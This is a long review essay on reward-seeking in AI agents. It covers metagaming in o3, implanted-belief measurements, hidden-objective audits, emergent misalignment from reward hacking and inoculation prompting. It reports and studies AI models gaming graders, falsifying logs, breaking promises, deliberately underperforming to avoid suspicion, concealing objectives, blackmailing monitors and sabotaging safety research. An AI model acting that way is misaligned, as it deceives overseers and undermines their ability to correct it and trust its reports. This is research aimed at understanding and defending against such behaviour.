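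Suppose the agent weights reward by the probability it assigns to being scored, and gives saving effort a constant weight of 0.05. In training it puts that probability at 90 per cent, so reward outweighs saving effort by 0.9 to 0.05. In deployment it puts the probability at 1 per cent, so saving effort outweighs reward by 0.05 to 0.01. Training is unlikely to correct this if the agent is never that confident during training that nobody is scoring. The motive competing with reward could also be a good one, in which case the agent would behave better without a grader than with one.

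### A critic that learns the evaluator's mistakes

The behavioural selection model treats the agent as a whole. *What Values May an AI Learn?* looks instead at the critic, a part of some agents that is trained to predict reward. The essay describes a hypothetical chatbot in which an actor proposes a reply and a world model predicts how the user will respond. The critic reads the world model's internal activity and gives the reply a value. If the value is low, the actor tries again, so the critic in effect determines the chatbot's goals.

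The critic might come to value honesty, because users give low scores to statements they can tell are false. It would then compare each reply with what the world model represents as true. But the world model also represents what the user believes, since it needs that to predict the user's response, and comparing the reply with those beliefs is about as simple. Suppose the user correctly judges whether the reply is true in 95 of 100 scored replies and is wrong in the other five. A critic that values truth mispredicts those five rewards, while one that values agreement with the user mispredicts none. Each time the user believes a false reply and scores it well, training weakens the critic's preference for honesty a little more.

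*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the same choice, between a direct translator and a human simulator, but here the result determines what the agent does. The argument that the critic will end up modelling the reward process is persuasive for this design when the scores contain mistakes that the critic can predict. Critics don't always do so, however. The CoinRun agent's critic, for example, learned to value places near the wall.

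Many systems also use a critic differently. In PPO, it supplies the baseline during training and is not used to choose the agent's actions afterwards. The essay acknowledges that current language models have no separate critic of the kind it describes, and that they begin by imitating human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. It suggests keeping the world model from learning about the people who give rewards, or fixing the critic's values early in training. The first would be difficult for a chatbot because its world model has to predict people.

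### Motives that change after training

All of these accounts predict the motives an agent has when training ends. In a clarification of May 2026, Mallen wrote that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an agent's reflection affects its motives, and that reflection might turn out to be the main influence on them. Mallen compared reflection to human culture, which explains much of what people want that evolution does not.

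An agent that reflects on its goal of scoring highly on the current task has to decide what that goal means if it gains control of the scoring, or if the task has no score. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that if such an agent also cares slightly about something long-term, the long-term goal could become dominant, because only a long-term goal gives the agent a reason to preserve its motives.

Such a change would not have to be common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, considers many copies of a model that share notes or a memory. If one conversation in 100,000 leads a copy to adopt an ambitious goal, a million conversations will produce about ten such copies, and any of them could try to pass the goal on. As an example of a character trait spreading this way, Mallen cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The comparison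 is loose, because a nickname is much easier to copy than a goal. But if goals can spread this way, testing a model before release shows only the goals it had at the start.

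## Evidence that language models reason about their graders

Researchers have to examine existing models to learn whether any of them chooses its actions by what it believes its grader rewards, since they can't settle this with arguments about what training selects. Language models are well suited to this because their training data includes text about graders, and many of them write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

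Suppose the tidying robot runs on such a model. It might write that the camera covers only the rug, so it will start there. Stated reasoning like this can mislead, because the robot could write about the camera and then tidy the whole room, or tidy only the rug without mentioning the camera. Its behaviour might reveal that it is reasoning about the camera, for example if it spends ten minutes working out where the lens points, which tidying doesn't require. Researchers could also look inside the network for activity that tracks whether the camera is on.

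None of these signs shows that a belief about the grader guides what the model does. A better test, as with the robot that hears about a new judge, is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where they define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

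### Reasoning about what lies outside the scenario

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. They took the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a language model, it means "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". This includes reasoning that is wrong about those mechanisms or doesn't settle whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use.

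In a test called Log Falsification, the model must record values that break a required limit, and it can avoid penalties by faking them. Its chain of thought included speculation that another language model might rate how believable the answer was, and that the training environment might check for certain keywords.

Over this stretch of training, which included no alignment tasks, the model became more likely to remark that it was facing an alignment test. The rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense, as an automated monitor judged it from the chain of thought, rose on both kinds of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report a similar increase in OpenAI's more recent training runs.

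In Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth. The model also didn't get much better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it afterwards, so it seems to have become more inclined to bring the subject up. Incentives also mattered. In a quiz where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, and so has a reason to underperform, it talked more and more about evaluation as training went on. There was no such increase when a low score would block deployment.

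The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often as training went on. It wasn't clearly behaving worse overall, though. In a survey where it could hide its answers from a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. It also came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking, so a search for only "reward" would have missed some of this reasoning.

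### An ambiguous fall after safety training

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training, and the results differed widely between tests. On an impossible coding task, used to test whether a model falsely claims to have finished, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of responses. On the quiz where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

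In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Two different changes could explain this apparent success. The model may have learned to report the true values for good reasons, in which case it no longer needs to think about who is checking. Or it may have learned that true values score well and stopped writing about graders while still responding to them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which had happened.

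Metagaming is much rarer in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations at OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT turns. These samples came from different models, and reviewers could detect metagaming only in what a model wrote down, so the results are weak evidence of how often a deployed model takes a grader into account.

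### Following a hint against instructions

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up to the metagaming work, reduces the scenario to choosing a number. The prompt contains an instruction and a field hinting that an odd number would earn the reward. Late in capabilities training, o3 followed the hint over the instruction more often than an earlier copy or the released model did.

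The model ignored the hint when the field was named "cost" or "loss", but over training it became more likely to follow the hint when the field was named "score" or "grade". The researchers also wrote the hint in brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. Late in training, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

Confusion about what the user wanted is a poor explanation for why the late model followed the hint. The model still followed it some of the time after reading that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to, and even after a warning that a person would read its reasoning whenever it disobeyed. It often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

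None of this shows why the model wanted the reward. In the discussion of the experiment, one commenter argued that the model must care about reward on the current task, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would not risk exposure for such a small reward. Another replied that the model could reasonably expect no serious retraining over such a trivial lapse, so cheating would barely endanger a hidden goal. The second commenter has a point, which also applies to Mallen and Shlegeris's honest test. That test distinguishes the two kinds of agent only if the agent believes that failing has consequences.

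### Exploiting biases it had only read about

A model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a trick. Researchers can avoid this by training beliefs about the grader into the model beforehand. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising answers that advise someone to see a doctor. A language model then wrote many documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that treated these biases as established facts. Training on the documents taught Haiku about the biases but hardly changed how often it exploited them.

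Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47. They held out the other five by removing every demonstration where one could have applied and ensuring that none affected the simulated reward model's scores.

The model nevertheless began to exploit the five held-out biases substantially more often. One of these biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had never demonstrated or rewarded such verses, so the model was not simply repeating a reinforced habit. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the model exploited reward-model biases much less, so its behaviour depended on the documents. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out biases gave similar results.

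In another test, the model encountered a new bias only in its prompt, which contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with unnecessary code blocks. The researchers then asked about a solar panel from a different article and checked whether the answer came in a code block. To test whether the model would copy any group's biases, they also tried articles about four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. The trained model followed the biases of reward models more often than those of the other groups. Before it learned to exploit any biases, the difference was close to zero.

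Marks and colleagues showed that a language model can learn something as general as "do what reward models like" and apply it to facts it was never rewarded for using. They created this disposition deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces it. Such an objective can also be hard to discover by talking to the model. The researchers had trained theirs to conceal its objective, and a team that could only send it prompts failed to find the objective in more than 70 hours of combined work. Three teams that also had the model's weights and training data succeeded.

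### Why one implanted belief is not enough

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, use similar documents to measure models whose aims are unknown, because the models' stated reasoning was too unreliable. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two copies of o3 from different points in its training mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least 7 per cent of transcripts contained such an action without any mention of the grader.

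The main tests concern harmless choices of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. If a model reads that its grader prefers comprehensions and starts writing them, it might want to please the grader, or it might infer that users like comprehensions too and want to please the users.

In one early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. In such trials, the model's behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please.

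The remedy is to train the model to believe that its grader and its users prefer different things. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, concern for users can't be the reason, and neither can a fixed habit, which would show up equally in both copies.

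Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents describe what the parties reward or prefer, but never how AI models respond, so the model has no example to imitate. The grader is compared with three other parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The researchers included the law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on a model writing code.

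### Measuring the gap

Take a feature such as comprehensions. Let $p$ be the share of responses that contain it from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $q$ the share from the copy that believes the rival party does. Højmark and colleagues measure the gap as

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each term is the log-odds that a response contains the feature. A positive result means the model's responses follow the grader's preference.

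The logarithm matters for features that a model already uses nearly always or nearly never. A rate of 95 per cent can rise by only 5 points, however strongly the model responds to its grader. In log-odds, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent is about as large as one from 50 to 84, since each multiplies the odds by just over five. The odds are infinite at 100 per cent, so the researchers add one imaginary response with the feature and one without before calculating each rate.

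### Checking the method on models with a known target

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they put the model in a workspace where the three parties wanted different things, told it to act for one of them, and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own wish, and trained the copy on the edited runs.

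On short Python exercises, the method always identified whom each model was built to please. Two copies of the model built to please graders, one that believed the grader wanted comprehensions and one that believed users did, differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used them.

The model trained to please users was the exception, siding slightly with the grader over users on three of the four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing model was the least thoroughly trained of the three. When asked directly, it named users as its target 82 per cent of the time, while the other two named theirs 99 and 94 per cent of the time. Its training still moved the measure towards users on all four tests.

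That defence is plausible, but if a model trained to please users can score slightly in favour of the grader, a single small positive gap is weak evidence of what a model mainly pursues. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is easier to trust, because both versions were given the same documents.

### Siding with the grader as training went on

The study's main results are about such changes. The researchers took four checkpoints, or saved copies, from o3's capabilities training and made 36 altered versions of each, covering every pair of parties, three features of coding style and both directions of belief. They ran the altered versions on 14 coding tests.

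On average, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against each of the grader's three rivals. The researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that each gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps that didn't involve the grader, such as the one between users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short exercises, but on a test that mixed coding with ethical dilemmas, the probability that o3 had come to favour the grader more over users was only 0.17.

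Siding with a grader about loops harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a conflict over honesty. The model can finish a programming job only with a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gap these shares imply.

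| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that its grader rewards finishing, but it had done so about as often before it read any documents, so that belief didn't make it more dishonest. Believing that its grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the job done. Because it kept its word when it thought the grader would approve, the result gives little assurance that it would do so in a case that nobody grades.

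At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because training on so much text about honesty made the subject more salient. The gap on Log Falsification was also small early in training and large late.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with flawed tests, which the models had learned to pass by editing the test files. On comprehension exercises, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi one. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to do that.

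### Other explanations for the rise

The late o3 checkpoint might simply make better use of the documents. All four checkpoints recalled the implanted preferences about equally well when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them more often while working on a task, even among responses of similar length. On ten of the tests, among the 20 per cent of responses with the longest reasoning, the share mentioning the preferences rose from roughly 1 per cent to 11 per cent.

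Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent against each rival. This is reassuring, but it is based on little data, because the filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten tests. Better recall probably accounts for part of the rise.

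The researchers could rule out some explanations more firmly than others. The trend also appears in plain percentages, so the logarithm didn't create it, and it appears among responses of matched length. They have less evidence on whether the late checkpoint found the documents about graders more believable than the rest. Its realism ratings fell by similar amounts for every party, but the rating a model gives a document may not match how deeply it absorbs that document in training. They also haven't tested a rival closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide. A model that had become more focused on programming might pay more attention to a code grader for that reason alone.

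All the evidence about growth comes from one training run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and a long research project might give different results. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so if researchers found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to implant the beliefs. More capable models may recognise implanted beliefs and hide their reaction to them.

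### Newer models and their internal activity

Newer models show related behaviour without implanted beliefs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

Anthropic looked for signs that its models represent graders internally, and reported the results in its June 2026 system card, the safety report released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, simple probes of Fable 5's internal activity could distinguish training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. Both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders became sharper over training. When the researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour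 changed and it earned less reward in training.

The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the network's activity directly. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the model's own words. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

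In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) classify the Opus and Fable results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. The distinction matters for Opus 4.8 because a model could be aware of a grader and ignore it. The Fable 5 experiment goes further, since altering the representation changed the model's behaviour. But interfering with a network can lower its reward simply by making it work less well. The evidence would be stronger if making the network represent a grader with different preferences shifted the model's behaviour to suit them.

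### Is it just working out the task?

Any language model has to infer what the writer of a prompt wants. Somebody who sets a programming exercise usually wants the program to pass certain checks, so thinking about those checks is part of doing the exercise well. On this view, reasoning about graders is ordinary task inference, and the idea of a boundary around "the scenario" is confused. Two people could send the same request, one counting the marking as part of the task and the other not, and the model could not tell them apart.

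Some of the evidence for metagaming is open to this objection. In one transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya present, the model was asked whether a piece of text is part of a process developers use to oversee it, which it could hardly answer without thinking about oversight. The count of metagaming also depends on what the monitor classifies as metagaming, but that wouldn't explain why the count rose during training if the monitor applied the same standard throughout.

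Mallen and Shlegeris pointed out that an agent that wants to please its developers will act differently from a reward-seeker once it knows that the developers dislike something the grader rewards, such as hard-coded answers.

When its beliefs about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants conflicted, the late o3 checkpoint usually went with the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether they pass tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the leadership wanted. The experiment with odd numbers also suggests that the model favours the grader, but it is weaker evidence because a prompt with a stray field about rewards looks rather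 like a puzzle in which the aim is to spot the hint.

A narrower version of the task-inference view is still possible: the model may have learned that passing is the task in anything resembling a marked exercise, but treat ordinary requests quite differently. That would fit with the rarity of metagaming in real use and with the everyday experience that coding assistants mostly do what people ask. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. Their measurements come from coding tests, many of which look like exercises.

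An experiment could check this by giving the same pair of altered models one programming job twice, once with hidden tests and a score, and once halfway through a conversation with a user who explains what the program is for. If the models sided with the grader only when the job came with tests, they would have learned a rule about exercises. If they did so both times, beliefs about the grader would be guiding them even where nothing suggests that anyone is grading. The researchers would also have to check that the models recalled the implanted beliefs during the conversation, because forgetting them could also stop the models from siding with the grader there.

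## How rewarding an exploit changes behaviour elsewhere

Suppose the tidying robot scores 1 for a room where it pushed the clothes under the sofa. Training strengthens whatever led it to do that. The robot might have learned a single trick that works wherever there is a sofa, or a general habit of satisfying evaluators by any means available. If it runs on a language model, which was trained on much text about honest and dishonest workers, it might also have started to act like a dishonest worker, with the other faults such characters usually have. Researchers call such a character a persona.

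These possibilities lead to different predictions about a language model that has earned reward by passing programming tests without solving the problems.

| What the model learned | A programming task with a new flaw | Another kind of task with a visible score | A chance to do harm that no grader would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick | Exploits it only if the old trick works | No change | No change |
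| A habit of satisfying evaluators | Looks for the flaw | Looks for whatever scores well | No change, or better behaviour in case somebody is grading |
| A bad persona | Probably exploits it | Probably exploits it | Behaves worse |

### Does the exploiting spread?

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tried this with harmless exploits, training models to imitate an assistant that games the stated scoring method of small tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. One example, given in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), is a thank-you note whose score depends on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. The models went on to exploit tasks they had never seen, including more realistic ones and ones that involved worse cheating (as summarised by Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*),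 so they must have learned more than a single trick.

A model may also get better at exploiting flaws without becoming more inclined to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses programming problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. After training on some of the exploits, Qwen models used the remaining exploits more often, but only when asked to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used them more often whether or not they were asked.

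Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on tasks with exploitable scoring, and the exploiting spread unevenly even among programming tasks. They then gave the model problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of these problems but only slightly on another. The rate also rose only slightly on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, though the model had often cheated on those before training. Most of what it learned seems to be tricks for one kind of problem.

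Ordinary training seems to increase exploiting across a broader range of settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, using eight settings where a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer-service assistant has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. Exploiting rose in all four models, by 32 to 170 per cent relative to its earlier rate. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

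That pattern fits a habit of satisfying evaluators that is strongest on tasks similar to those used in training. But part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models got stuck before they had a chance to cheat. It is also unclear how many exploits the models' developers had rewarded.

### Misbehaviour that no grader rewarded

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supported the idea that teaching a model a narrow fault could also give it a bad persona, though the results above can be explained without one. After learning to write insecure code without warning the user, models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This broad change after narrow training is now called emergent misalignment. Denison and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that reinforcing some exploits can lead a language model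 to worse ones.

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, but MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar change after reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The models first learned about possible exploits from synthetic documents or the prompt. Once they had learned to use them, they misbehaved on all six of the study's tests. They pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although the coding rewards had not depended on any of this behaviour.

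Safety training based on human feedback helped, provided it was diverse. It could also leave a model that behaved well in some contexts and badly in others.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including how often the model uses blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it frames a colleague. The score rose as the cheating began, and runs that learned to cheat ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause it.

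Jose and Stastny also tried to change what the model associated with cheating. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge an act by its results. When this model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions became markedly more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone. This is the best evidence for the persona explanation, because learning a trick or a habit of satisfying graders would not make a model's ethical answers depend on how its training documents described reward hackers.

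Changing an association that the model already had was harder. Another 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. After training on them, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. They used only one model and one set of tasks.

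### Weaker replications and a failed one

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results when they repeated the Anthropic experiment with two open Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). In one of the most misaligned runs, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged over the six tests. The larger Olmo model, trained in the same way, misbehaved in about 6 per cent.

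Most of that 12.8 per cent came from a single test, in which the model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time. The model plays a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can fabricate the violation. A model with a bad persona might do that, but so might one that has learned to raise whatever number it seems to be judged by, since the expansion would increase the assistant's own returns. The misbehaviour rates on the other five tests add up to only 12 percentage points, so this run is weak evidence of a broad change in character.

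Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable programming tasks and found almost no broader misalignment. Both models learned to cheat without being told how. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and at one point found a way to make every test appear to pass. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong program. But their misalignment scores stayed near zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed even before the training.

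Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. A strong drive for reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a score to game, but the models often tried one exploit and stopped. In a maze task, they rarely searched the files for the reward function, although they exploited it when they found it. But Højmark and colleagues found that the two models Redwood Research trained from the same starting points sided more with their graders after training, so a habit of satisfying graders probably formed alongside the tricks.

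Both starting models become misaligned when they imitate insecure code, so immunity doesn't explain why the broader misalignment did not appear. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious persona. The basic version of the Llama replication used no such documents, but its prompts described the exploits. So in all the reinforcement-learning experiments that produced broad misalignment, the model had been told about the exploits beforehand, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered them. This difference could matter, but the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and training settings.

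Yudelson and Ivanov tried once to elicit the misalignment. Partway through training, they began telling the model that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned system. The model's reward dropped for a while, but then it resumed cheating without ever mentioning the warning, and its misalignment scores barely changed. This is only modest evidence against the persona explanation, because the model had learned to cheat before it saw the warning.

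The o3 training run is a less direct comparison. OpenAI found no sign of a misaligned persona in it, even as the model reasoned more about graders, and two of the tests from the Anthropic study found no misbehaviour. The run shows that a model can reason more and more about graders without turning malicious, but because successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout that stretch of training, it can't show what frequent rewards for cheating would have done.

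A model can also learn to break its rules while still claiming to follow them, instead of adopting a persona that cheats openly. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that told it to avoid harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, which it learned to do. Before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". A model without the constitution did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

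### Giving permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with instructions that permit or request the exploit, then leave those instructions out when people use the model. This might help if cheating does harm by making the model act like a cheat, because using a permitted exploit isn't cheating. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to use exploits, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found the same, and inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

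A calculation with invented numbers shows how permission could make such a difference. Suppose a dishonest assistant would cheat on a task 90 per cent of the time and an honest one 5 per cent. An observer who sees an assistant cheat should multiply the odds that it is dishonest by 18, which raises a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Now suppose the instructions permit cheating, so that an honest assistant would cheat 80 per cent of the time and a dishonest one still 90 per cent. Seeing an assistant cheat then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the probability stays at about 1 per cent. Training would have a similar effect, without carrying out this calculation, if it strengthened each persona according to how likely that persona was to produce the rewarded behaviour.

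Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose much the same mechanism. They suggest that an instruction that already brings out a behaviour makes the training examples less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They also found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained the *School of Reward Hacks* examples, and another contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers were harmless, so whatever the model picks up from its training data is broader than a moral judgement about cheating.

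Inoculation can also reduce the exploiting itself. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the visible test but failed others. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. In four other comparisons, the instructions that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

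In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project wrote that the original theory was that a model would stay obedient if its instructions matched what training rewarded. The commenter had come to think that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

The effect of inoculation prompting varies. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, and on two of their tests, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely learned to correct those claims.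 Mallen notes that Wichers and colleagues used quite specific prompts, an approach that assumes developers know in advance how a model will cheat, whereas general prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

When inoculation works, it is evidence for the persona explanation. The exploit earns the same reward with or without permission, so if the model were learning only a trick or a habit of satisfying graders, a sentence in the prompt granting permission should hardly affect whether it later frames a colleague. But the model may still learn the bad persona and tie it to the training prompt, so that the persona only seems to disappear when the prompt is removed.

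### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility for inoculation and two other remedies. They asked models the usual questions about wishes, boredom and making money, then repeated them with some feature of the training data in the prompt.

One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. When 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code and the rest ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when the prompt asked it to answer in a code template. Another remedy is to train on good conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the template was only 0.41 per cent, but that was still about ten times the rate without the template. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen a similar result in a model that had learned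 real exploits, which still misbehaved in some contexts after safety training.

Inoculation also left triggers for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", though the original model did not. In another test, the trigger was an instruction that meant the opposite of the one used in training.

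A code template was enough to make these models give bad answers about wishes and money, so they had learned more than a coding trick. The pattern best fits a persona that appears only in certain contexts. This also makes clean test results weaker evidence, because GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions until it was given the template. Yudelson and Ivanov's models behaved well on those questions too, but their tests of models acting as agents are more reassuring because they cover a wider range of situations.

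Dubiński and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and they trained most of their models to imitate text written by another model. To get closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs, they had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. When the exact prompt reappeared, 11.6 per cent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Reworded and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. The problem may be smaller in real reinforcement learning, although training on their own outputs did not help every model they tried.

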